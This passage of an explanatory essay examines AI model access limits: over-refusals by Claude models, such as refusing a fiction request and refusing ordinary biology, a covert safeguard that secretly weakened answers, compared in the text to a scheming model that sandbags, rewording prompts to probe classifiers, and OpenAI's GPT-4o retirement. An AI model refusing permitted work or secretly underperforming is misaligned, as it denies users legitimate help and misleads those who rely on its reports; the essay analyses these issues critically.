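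Cases like this make misuse harder to dismiss as a novelist's worry. A trained scientist with an institution behind them asked for help with a more transmissible virus, and looked for a way round the refusal. But the cases don't show that the scientist meant to hurt anyone, since researchers also modify viruses to learn how to defend against them. Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions partly because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research, which suggests that it wasn't sure of their intent either. The cases also don't show how much Claude's help would have mattered. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* noted that the company's findings on biological weapons met some scepticism.

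Researchers could in principle get better evidence by asking people to attempt a set of laboratory steps on safe organisms, half of them with the unrestricted model and half with ordinary search tools, and measuring how much further the group with the model got. This would test the disputed claim more directly than a story about a grant application or a benchmark on viral shells, though it would not settle the question for a state laboratory with its own experts.

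### No way to show good intent

Unutmaz suspected that Fable refused even "hello" because his chat history was full of biology. The anonymous biologist likewise warned that an existing interest in biology could plausibly lead to a refusal of every question. Neither had access to the classifier, so this is a guess, but a system that scores a new message together with earlier material could produce that result. It would be perverse if Unutmaz's long record of ordinary cancer research counted against him, because such a record is about the best sign of good faith a user can offer.

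Users also can't solve this problem just by explaining their work. A safeguard that relaxed whenever someone claimed to be a scientist would stop very few people who want help with a weapon, because they can pose as researchers. Credentials are better evidence than a claim alone, but they have limits. In the chikungunya case, the user apparently had an affiliation that an honest applicant might also have.

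Anthropic responded by verifying users outside the chat. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. By late November, vetted life scientists could apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2. The program addresses the problem for professionals whose employers can vouch for them, but it came late and does less for people who fall between professionals and casual users. A student with an unusual project, or a patient reading about their own rare disease, may have no organisation to apply through. The August retuning probably helps them with most questions, but they still get the older model if their question touches on toxicology.

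Vetting organisations first makes sense because an institution can be held responsible for what its members do. But it makes a person's access depend on where they work as well as on what they want to know.

### Who decides which questions people may ask

Unutmaz objected more broadly that "one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask". In one sense, a private company was only declining to sell part of its product, and he could put the same question to another model. But his objection is stronger if Fable is much better than its rivals at biology, as Anthropic said it was, because then no other model can make up for the refusal.

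Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. It has a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, though a spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in June that the company would do early-stage work on drugs that traditional companies did not find financially attractive. Media reports say it bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. There is no sign that Anthropic designed the biology block to hold back competitors, and it has since been giving other laboratories access. But a company that both develops drugs and decides which biologists may use its best model has a conflict of interest, and outsiders have reason to ask how it chooses them.

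Kauderer-Abrams described Anthropic as "always balancing" faster medical progress against the risk of misuse. Anthropic's position is partly that it should not decide this balance alone. It consulted the US government about expanding access to Mythos 5, and Amodei has proposed that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessors find the risks unacceptable.

The anonymous biologist thinks this makes matters worse. In the essay, the biologist partly blames Anthropic's talk of danger for the June ban and fears that regulators will copy Fable's launch safeguards into law. The biologist notes that the United States once treated cryptography as a munition, and argues that people who cite aviation or medicine as models for AI regulation overlook the regulations that governments later abandoned.

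The critics don't all want the same thing. A public body with clear rules and a right of appeal might satisfy someone who objects to one company making the decision. It would not satisfy the biologist, who wants the technology to be available unless there is good evidence of unusual harm. The cryptography example shows that governments can restrict a useful technology for bad reasons. It is less helpful on biology, where waiting for clear evidence of mass harm could mean waiting until the harm has happened.

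### Lectures and inconsistent refusals

Other users complain less about losing an answer than about how the model treats them. In *I used to love Claude* (2026), an Android Authority writer describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious history. The model refused, saying it was uncomfortable presenting such material about a real religion as fact. The writer explained repeatedly that the story was fiction and that the texts might turn out to be forgeries, but Claude kept refusing, and the writer felt treated as a manipulator. When the writer then entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 wrote the scenario without objection.

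This was an over-refusal by the model itself, so retuning the biology classifier would not fix it. The writer did run into a classifier in another project, about imaginary life around a real star. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 as soon as biology came up, and Opus 4.8 answered a much narrower question than the writer had asked, apparently to keep the reply "safe".

This kind of inconsistency is not surprising, because language models normally compose answers with some randomness, so a model can accept a borderline request in one chat and refuse it in another. If a model refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time, two people who send it in separate, otherwise identical chats will get different outcomes 42% of the time. A refusal also becomes part of the conversation the model is responding to, and further argument may look like pressure. That would explain why starting again worked when explaining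 did not.

It also makes such refusals hard to defend as protection. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, someone who tries it in three new chats has less than a 3% chance of being refused in all of them. A person determined to cause harm will keep trying, so the refusals are more likely to stop someone like a novelist, who assumes that the first answer reflects a fixed rule.

The writer's evidence is limited to one person's experience, and when they deliberately tried to provoke refusals one weekend in July, only one of about half a dozen chats produced real resistance. They suspected that Anthropic had tightened its models to satisfy the government after the June order, but their only evidence was the timing. They also acknowledged that many people use Claude every day without meeting the problem. The story does show that the same model, given the same prompts, could both refuse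 and comply, and that a patient explanation did not make the difference.

The wording of the message can make either kind of mistake better or worse. Fable's July notice told users that its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. That may have annoyed biologists, but it blamed the safeguard rather than the user. Sonnet 5 gave a moral reason for refusing the alien story, which implied that the request or the person making it was at fault. A writer who gets the first kind of message knows to try another tool, while one who gets the second is more likely to argue, as the writer in this case did without success.

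Tone may matter more when the user is in distress. Someone who has taken a long time to tell anyone that they are thinking about suicide could feel rejected again if a chatbot replies only with a stock refusal and a telephone number. Even if the referral is good advice, the abrupt end to the conversation could make them less willing to tell a doctor or a friend. This is an inference from how people tend to respond to rejection, not a measured effect of chatbot refusals. Some answers would put the person in more danger, but a model can decline to describe a method of self-harm and still stay in the conversation, ask whether the person is safe, and help them reach someone who can be with them.

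## Why open-source developers and independent researchers object to gated access and hidden limits

Under the rules Anthropic set for Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests that looked like work on building a frontier language model, without telling the user. Biologists whose questions it turned away, by contrast, saw a notice.

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction within about two days but kept it in place. Many of the people Anthropic angered build or study AI models outside the largest companies. They had several objections, some of which became much weaker once the safeguard was visible.

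### What Anthropic planned to hide

Anthropic described the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card and has since rewritten the passage. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It listed three ways Anthropic could weaken an answer: changing the prompt before it reached the model, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal processing in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of parameters so that the model did worse at this kind of work.

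In each case the user would still be talking to Fable. Some press accounts missed this, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which reported that researchers had found Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. But the backlash began with a paragraph in the card rather than with people catching spoiled answers, so it is poor evidence of how much work the safeguard damaged.

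The targets included software for preparing and running a model's first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. Assuming they made all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of Fable's answers to them if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

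Anthropic still gives its reasons for the restriction in the current *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It worries about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admits it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but a safeguard also stops people willing to break them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason, which was that Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

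*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's technical reason for the secrecy, which is that people can probe a visible safeguard. Each notice shows them that the classifier caught a prompt, so they can keep changing the wording until the notices stop. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has published a method that automates this search. An attacker can learn much less from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic thought it could target the safeguard narrowly, without a wide safety margin, and release the model sooner with very few false positives.

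### The backlash and the reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions to the policy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called it "appalling" and "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" raised the status of the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Goldman found that AI safety experts who typically side with Anthropic were also critical. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to develop an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

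Several of these critics had something at stake. Lambert works on alternatives to closed models. Will Brown, who said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, leads research at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Ball later announced that he was joining OpenAI, The Free Press reported. Their interests don't make them wrong, and those who best understand a limit on AI development are mostly AI developers. The same caution applies to praise. Andrej Karpathy called Fable a "super exciting release", while admitting that its safeguards were too trigger-happy, the month after he joined Anthropic.

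On 10 June Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did, and programmers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, noting in the changelog that a visible fallback had replaced the earlier safeguard.

Anthropic left one passage about the old version in the card's section on the model's welfare. Early prototypes had made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show what Anthropic called apparent distress, although the launched version did not increase those signs. Engineers evidently can't reduce a model's skill at one task and be sure that nothing else will change.

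Anthropic immediately acknowledged that the reversal might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported that Fable had already handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was so good that they would have missed the switch without the notice. Another researcher, commenting on one of Lambert's posts, had a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning flagged, though perhaps by a different classifier. Two anecdotes can't show how common false positives are, but neither request sounds like an attempt to build a rival to Claude.

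### Whether a user can tell a limit from a fault

Language models make ordinary mistakes, so users find it hard to tell when a hidden safeguard has caused a bad answer. An engineer might find that training code written by Fable runs at half the speed she expected. She may have described the problem badly, the task may be too hard for the model, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. Each cause calls for a different response. If she knew about the safeguard, she would switch to another tool, but otherwise she may spend days rewriting her prompt.

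The safeguard also creates doubt among people whose answers it never weakens. Anthropic's estimate implies about three weakened answers in every 10,000 requests. If Fable also answers 5% of requests poorly through ordinary error, that adds about 500 bad answers. Someone who blames the safeguard for a bad answer will almost always be wrong, but can't rule it out in any particular case.

Anthropic did disclose the safeguard in the card, and a company that wanted to deceive everyone could have left it out. But the disclosure was easy to miss. In its launch post, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered, omitted this one, and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. A customer who read only the post would reasonably have concluded that Fable had no hidden limits.

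The details of a security measure sometimes need to stay secret, but that doesn't justify hiding when it has been used. A bank doesn't publish its rules for spotting fraud, but it doesn't pretend that a blocked payment went through. Anthropic could likewise have kept its classifier's rules secret while admitting that it had limited an answer. It said that even this admission would help attackers, which is probably true. But the LessWrong essay raises the question of why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic used visible ones for hacking and biological weapons, where an attacker's success could be more dangerous. Anthropic explained that robust visible safeguards take time to build and that it wanted to launch quickly. Lambert answered that a company shouldn't release a model if it can't meet its safety targets.

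The essay also compares the safeguard to scheming, in which an AI system appears to cooperate while pursuing some other goal. Researchers worry especially about a model that secretly performs below its ability. Anthropic's card assesses a related risk, that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic could reply that people chose its safeguard, which was narrow and documented, whereas a scheming model would pursue aims nobody had chosen. The difference is real, but the engineer with the slow code can't observe it.

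The deception objection was therefore largely right about the original policy, and the visible fallback mostly answers it. The same critic, Lambert, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now test Fable in his work and know whether it was restricted. The silent manipulation had cost him more trust than a restriction on access would have. Users still have to take Anthropic's word that it has no other hidden limits. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that the integrity of an AI system cannot be verified by technical means, although researchers have proposed partial checks on what a company is serving.

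### Whether outsiders can study a model that may hold back

A hidden limit can also spoil an experiment. If an independent tester finds that Fable solves 40% of a set of problems about training large models, the score could reflect the model's ability or the safeguard. Running more trials won't show which, because the safeguard may weaken the model's answers in the same way every time. Published comparisons would then understate what the company's own staff can do with the model.

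METR, an outside group that measures what AI systems can do, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The results were useful evidence about the underlying model, but they could not show how the public version would behave. Few research groups get this kind of access.

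Making the safeguard visible solves most of the measurement problem, because a tester can now record which questions went to Opus 4.8 and report them separately. Users can also report mistakes now that they can tell when the safeguard has intervened. According to the LessWrong essay, such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. Before the reversal, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives. They can now look for them, and Anthropic itself says there are more to find.

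Even when a limit is visible, it still denies researchers the model's help. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but its critics doubt that anyone can separate restricted work from other research so cleanly. Safety researchers also train models and study their internal workings, often with the same tools that a commercial laboratory would use. The LessWrong author asked friends in the field whether their work would trigger the original safeguard, and almost none could tell. SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, complained that Fable was filtering its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). This work is different from training a frontier model, but it is close to the chip optimisation that Anthropic later cited as a security concern. It is unclear from outside whether Anthropic would consider the filtering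 a mistake.

Lambert thinks the damage goes beyond individual projects. He argues that science advances when independent people test and accept one another's ideas, so a few companies can't do it alone, however good their models are. He wanted Anthropic to set up a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards. This seems reasonable, since Anthropic was already planning something similar for biologists. A university group that can't afford to train a frontier model poses little of the danger Anthropic describes, though Anthropic would have to check that it wasn't passing the model's help on to someone who could.

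### One rule for rivals and another for the lab

The restriction does not apply to Anthropic. Its own researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on the next models, as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out. If the models speed up research as much as Anthropic assumed when it imposed the restriction, its lead could grow because others can't use them in the same way.

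Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This doesn't quite follow, because a laboratory in second place could use the leader's model to overtake it, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model for frontier research, and the old leader could use that model to catch up. Howard's rule might spread power more evenly, but it could also lead laboratories to overtake one another repeatedly, each time with a more capable model.

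Still, the proposal points to a gap in Anthropic's argument. If the company is worried about the overall pace of AI development, its own use of the model adds to the problem. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down, but that it won't pause alone because less cautious developers could catch up. That position is coherent for a company that considers itself more careful than its rivals, but it gives those rivals little reason to agree, since they may think the same about themselves.

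The practical effect on large competitors may also be small. OpenAI and Google have strong models, so without Fable they lose only the difference between its help and that of their own systems. In the card, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance was speeding up its research but fell well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Academics and small start-ups lose more because they have no comparable model of their own, yet they are the least able to build the powerful systems that Anthropic fears. The restriction makes most sense against a well-funded developer that has the chips to train a frontier model but lacks a good enough AI assistant, which may describe some of the foreign laboratories Anthropic had in mind.

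*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, written by a former leader of the Google Brain team, adds an argument from fairness. It accepts limits on hacking and biological weapons but objects to the limit on language-model research, because Anthropic itself benefited greatly from research that others published openly. Past openness doesn't determine what is safe to share now, but it does make a permanent restriction harder to justify than a temporary one.

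### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

A company would keep its best model from competitors whether it sincerely feared they were reckless or only wanted to beat them. The rule alone is therefore very weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, and most of the other clues people cited are nearly as ambiguous.

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, which gave it a reason to protect its lead. It calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in its card. It also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so that threshold did not require the restriction. However, Anthropic had described the risk of accelerating other developers in a February report, four months before the launch, and it disclosed a safeguard that users might never have discovered.

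Better evidence would come from cases where safety and commercial motives would lead to different decisions. Anthropic says it is concerned about developers whose safeguards don't match the risks. If independent assessors found a competitor to be at least as careful as Anthropic, that concern would allow Anthropic to let the competitor use Fable for frontier work, whereas a purely commercial company would refuse. If Anthropic refused because it feared the overall pace of development, it would have to explain why its own research didn't add to the problem. It might reasonably say that it can't yet verify another company's safety, but then it should be willing to say what verification would be enough.

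According to the LessWrong essay, Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using its services to compete with it, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this would cover a small program that sorts invoices. Concern about catastrophe doesn't explain a ban that broad, but an ordinary wish to limit competition does. The classifier covers only frontier work. Safety would explain that much narrower scope, but so would a wish not to annoy the many customers who use Claude for everyday machine learning.

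Outsiders could judge Anthropic's motives better from choices that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic could show that it had limited its own use of a model for research when no competitor had done so, or that it had given rivals safety techniques it could have kept to itself. Records from before the launch would also help if they showed whether staff had debated danger or market share. Without such evidence, the most plausible reading is that Anthropic cared about both and never had to choose between them, because both favored the same decision.

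The suspected motive matters more for trust than for the merits of the rule, because whether a restriction benefits the public doesn't depend on whether the company adopted it for profit or out of sincere concern. But people who suspect a commercial motive will expect the company to drop its caution as soon as it becomes expensive, and they will take its next warning less seriously. Ball was making this point when he wrote about the status of the monopoly argument. He was describing how the policy would look, not showing that the argument was true.

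### The case for open weights

On 12 June, the day after revising the card, Anthropic switched off Fable for everyone in response to the US government's export order. This gave open-source developers a second example of what can happen to people who depend on someone else's server. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that the two events were pushing businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else can shut off. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions should be scrutinised if governments can also use them as leverage over the industry.

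In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that his colleagues instead want intelligence "that we can trust, that we can modify, and that we can control". People can more easily trust, modify and control a model when they have its weights.

A developer who runs an open model on her own machine knows that no company is adding a steering vector to it. She can save the exact version she tested, run it again next year, and let another laboratory repeat her experiment. This answers the deception objection much better than a promise does. But the model still isn't transparent, because nobody can simply read its billions of weights, and whoever trained it could have given it a hidden tendency before release. AI2's Olmo models go further by including the training data and code, and Lambert considers them a success for open science.

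The most straightforward benefit of open models is independence, because nobody else can switch off a copy that a hospital or university keeps on its own hardware. Open models also widen access, though not equally. In November Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, on his laptop, but the largest open models need expensive servers.

Developers who keep their weights closed reply that the same features make misuse harder to stop. Some users alter open models so that they refuse less, and they can run them without classifiers or monitoring. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. In the case of the export order, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic said that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to such attacks. But a company can fix a flaw in a closed model's safeguards for every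 user at once, while with open weights it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

The two sides are partly worried about different threats. Open-source developers fear a company or government that controls everyone's access, while closed developers fear the rare user who wants to cause a disaster. An open release protects against centralized control but removes most of the protection against that user.

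### Marginal risk and the open models' delay

The risk added by an open release depends on what a malicious user could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models, and looks at existing defences. The analyst then asks what the open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of them. For example, researchers might show that a model could explain how to make a pathogen, but not check whether a user could find an equally good explanation with a search engine.

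The method is fairer than treating all the information a model can provide as a new danger, but it can hide a gradual increase. Suppose five successive releases each make an attacker 10% more capable. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little to what is already available, yet the attacker ends up about 61% more capable than at the start. To avoid this, a regulator would also have to compare each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

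The delay between closed models and open ones matters for the same reason. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That estimate predates Mythos and Fable, so it can't show how long their particular abilities will remain exclusive to closed models. An open model can also match a closed one on general benchmarks and still be worse at virology or at finding software flaws. In June 2026 Schneier on Security, giving an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, advised readers to assume that other frontier models were no more than a few months behind Fable.

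If the public will soon get similar abilities anyway, restricting the most advanced model can achieve less, but there is also less reason to open it immediately. Opening a model that only matches existing open ones is the easiest decision to defend.

### How people judged earlier releases

OpenAI first tried a gradual release with GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It published only a much smaller version, saying that people could use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Some researchers were glad that a company was considering misuse before publishing. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had already trained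 and published their own copy, so withholding the original no longer achieved much.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI was right to delay GPT-2's release. Critics say the model was harmless and the warning was a false alarm. OpenAI could say that the delay gave others time to study the risks, and that caution was sensible when nobody knew how the model would be used. The lack of evident misuse is consistent with both views. It is also weak evidence about Fable, because a model that writes working exploits poses a different kind of risk from one that writes passable paragraphs.

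OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, in August 2025. This time it tested marginal risk directly. Its researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it still did not reach the company's High level. It added only a little to the biological capability already available from other open models. The result depended on how well OpenAI could imitate an attacker, but the test covered what people could turn gpt-oss into as well as the version they would download.

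The public argument was therefore less about danger. Developers liked the permissive licence and being able to run the smaller model on a good personal computer. Many also complained that the models refused too much and got facts wrong. OpenAI's own tests supported the complaint about facts. On a set of questions about people, the larger model gave false information 49% of the time and the smaller one 53%. Others objected that OpenAI had not released the training data, so outsiders could not fully study how it had made the models.

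In June 2026, about a week before Fable came out, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Lambert described as the company's first flagship model. He said the release and the anger at Anthropic could become a rallying point for open-source AI in the United States. That is an advocate's judgement, and it is more about who should supply AI than about whether this model was safe to publish. Lambert also called Fable "definitely the smartest model available to the general public", so a developer who switched to an open model to escape Anthropic's limits would give up some of the ability that had made those limits so frustrating.

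## Why some users claim a right to keep the model they chose

Developers can keep using an open model for years once they have downloaded it, but ChatGPT users can lose access to a model because it runs on OpenAI's servers. On 7 August 2025, many of them found that GPT-4o was no longer available. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, and it had been the default model for most users. Some had built their work around it, and others thought of it as a friend.

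### From removal to retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period and that old conversations now opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Programmers could still use the older models through the API. OpenAI wanted to remove a confusing menu by having GPT-5 automatically select how to handle each prompt.

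Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he said all paying users had it back and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it. He also called the sudden removal a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

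Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that getting GPT-4o back cost $20 a month. This was an odd result whatever one thought of the model. If it was a valuable support, people who couldn't pay had lost it, and if it was harmful, charging a subscription fee didn't protect anyone from it.

In late October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. Three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

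OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred the model's warmth. It had since given its newer models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

OpenAI's notice did not mention harm. But officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima. OpenAI may well have had both reasons, but users who argued about the model's popularity were responding only to the published one.

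*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o at about 100,000 people, while the *Journal* thought it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users could not. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Those subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. They were still a small minority, but OpenAI had made the model hard to reach before it counted how many people used it.

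### Sensitive conversations sent to another model

Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, subscribers who picked it did not always get it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

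Users noticed the switches in late September and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). In early September, OpenAI had given acute distress as an example of when it would switch models. Turley's description was much broader, since it also covers someone who describes a bad day at work but is in no danger.

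OpenAI had at least announced in a blog post that it was switching models, whereas Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit on AI research only in a long system card. But users had to think to ask which model was answering. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* observed that the model could change mid-conversation without the user noticing. Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would begin to display which model was answering, but campaigners say the screen kept showing GPT-4o while another model replied.

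A notice on every switched message would have addressed the secrecy, but it would not have satisfied people who had chosen GPT-4o specifically for emotional conversations, because those were the conversations OpenAI was moving to another model.

### What Lai found in the protest

The most careful study of the protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University (2026). Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing advertisements and duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and labelled it for ten signs of dependence or attachment.

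About 13% of the posts expressed reliance on the model as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. About 6% expressed both, and 59% received none of the ten labels. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Other users named the model and wrote about its soul. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) found similar language in Japanese and English posts.

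The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. Lai's codebook puts "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated and understood, under the same heading. The researchers agreed on that label for 143 posts but on the productivity label for only 55.

Lai then asked whether people who wrote about losing a choice also protested in a particular way. A program searched each post for set phrases and scored it from 0 to 3:

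- 0 if the post did not mention a loss of choice
- 1 if it implied some disruption
- 2 if it said outright that OpenAI had removed a choice
- 3 if it used the language of coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed"

The program also flagged two kinds of protest. In rights-based posts, users demanded consent, choice or a say in OpenAI's decisions. In grief-based posts, which Lai calls relational, they wrote of friendship, loss and betrayal. A post could be flagged as both.

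| Comparison | Rate in other posts | Rate in posts about lost choice | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based protest, score 1 or more | 14.9% | 27.7% | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) |
| Rights-based protest, score 2 or more | 14.9% | 30.6% | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) |
| Grief-based protest, score 1 or more | 13.4% | 19.3% | 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
| Grief-based protest, score 2 or more | 13.6% | 15.3% | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

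The risk ratio is the rate in posts about lost choice divided by the rate in other posts. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. Posts about lost choice were roughly twice as likely as other posts to make rights-based demands, but there was no clear difference in how often they expressed grief.

Lai concludes that the loss of choice was selectively associated with claims about rights. The link with rights is real in this sample, but it depends on few posts. At a score of 2, only 14.6% of posts made rights-based demands, about the same as at lower scores. The rate rose to 51.6% at a score of 3, but that is 16 of only 31 posts. Lai calls the pattern suggestive. The word "selectively" is harder to defend, because the first interval for grief extends to 2.28, so grief may have risen as much as talk of rights did.

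None of this shows that losing a choice caused people to demand rights. Lai compared words within the same posts, and someone who already thinks about software in terms of consumer rights is more likely both to write "forced" and to demand a say. The two measures are also close in meaning, since a person who complains that a company took away her choice has nearly claimed a right to it. All the posts responded to the same abrupt removal, so Lai could not compare them with posts from users who had lost a model after long notice.

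The counting also has problems. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so a few people's wording could affect the result, and intervals that treat each post as independent are too narrow. The phrase search also missed most of the posts that human readers thought were about lost choice. A company could run a much better test by randomly assigning users different notice periods before it retired a model, then comparing their complaints.

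### The campaign's own numbers

Campaigners overstated Lai's results. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, claimed that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's ratio can't show who joins, because it compares the wording of posts by people who were already using the protest's hashtag.

The movement also gathered its own evidence through a survey that opened in December 2025. The survey had 604 respondents according to the press release, or 645 according to a case that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI and selected journalists in May. In the press release, 75% of users reported more real-world human connection, and 79% of those who relied on GPT-4o for accessibility said the routing made it harder or impossible to use. Campaigners compared the model's benefits to those of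 antidepressants.

The survey had attention checks, and its authors published their analysis code, but neither can correct for who chose to answer. People who loved GPT-4o had the most reason to complete a survey about what losing it had done to them, while people it had harmed, or who had happily moved on, had little reason to. Respondents also had to recall how their lives had been months earlier. The campaign's evidence that therapists approved came from respondents' accounts of what their therapists thought.

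The campaign used X's official interface to collect 61,846 public posts dated August 2025 to March 2026. A language model labelled them using categories people designed. Of the posts with a clear theme, 44% concerned OpenAI's power over the model and its decisions about when to retire it, and 38% concerned the experience of using it. The most common reason for keeping the model was a trusted relationship. These figures are useful evidence of what campaigners argued about.

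The campaign's larger claim, of more than a million posts in total, is an estimate, and it doesn't show how many people took part. Accounts in Lai's sample averaged just under four posts each in nine days. At that rate, a million posts would come from about 260,000 accounts, or fewer if committed campaigners kept posting for months.

### What OpenAI owed its subscribers

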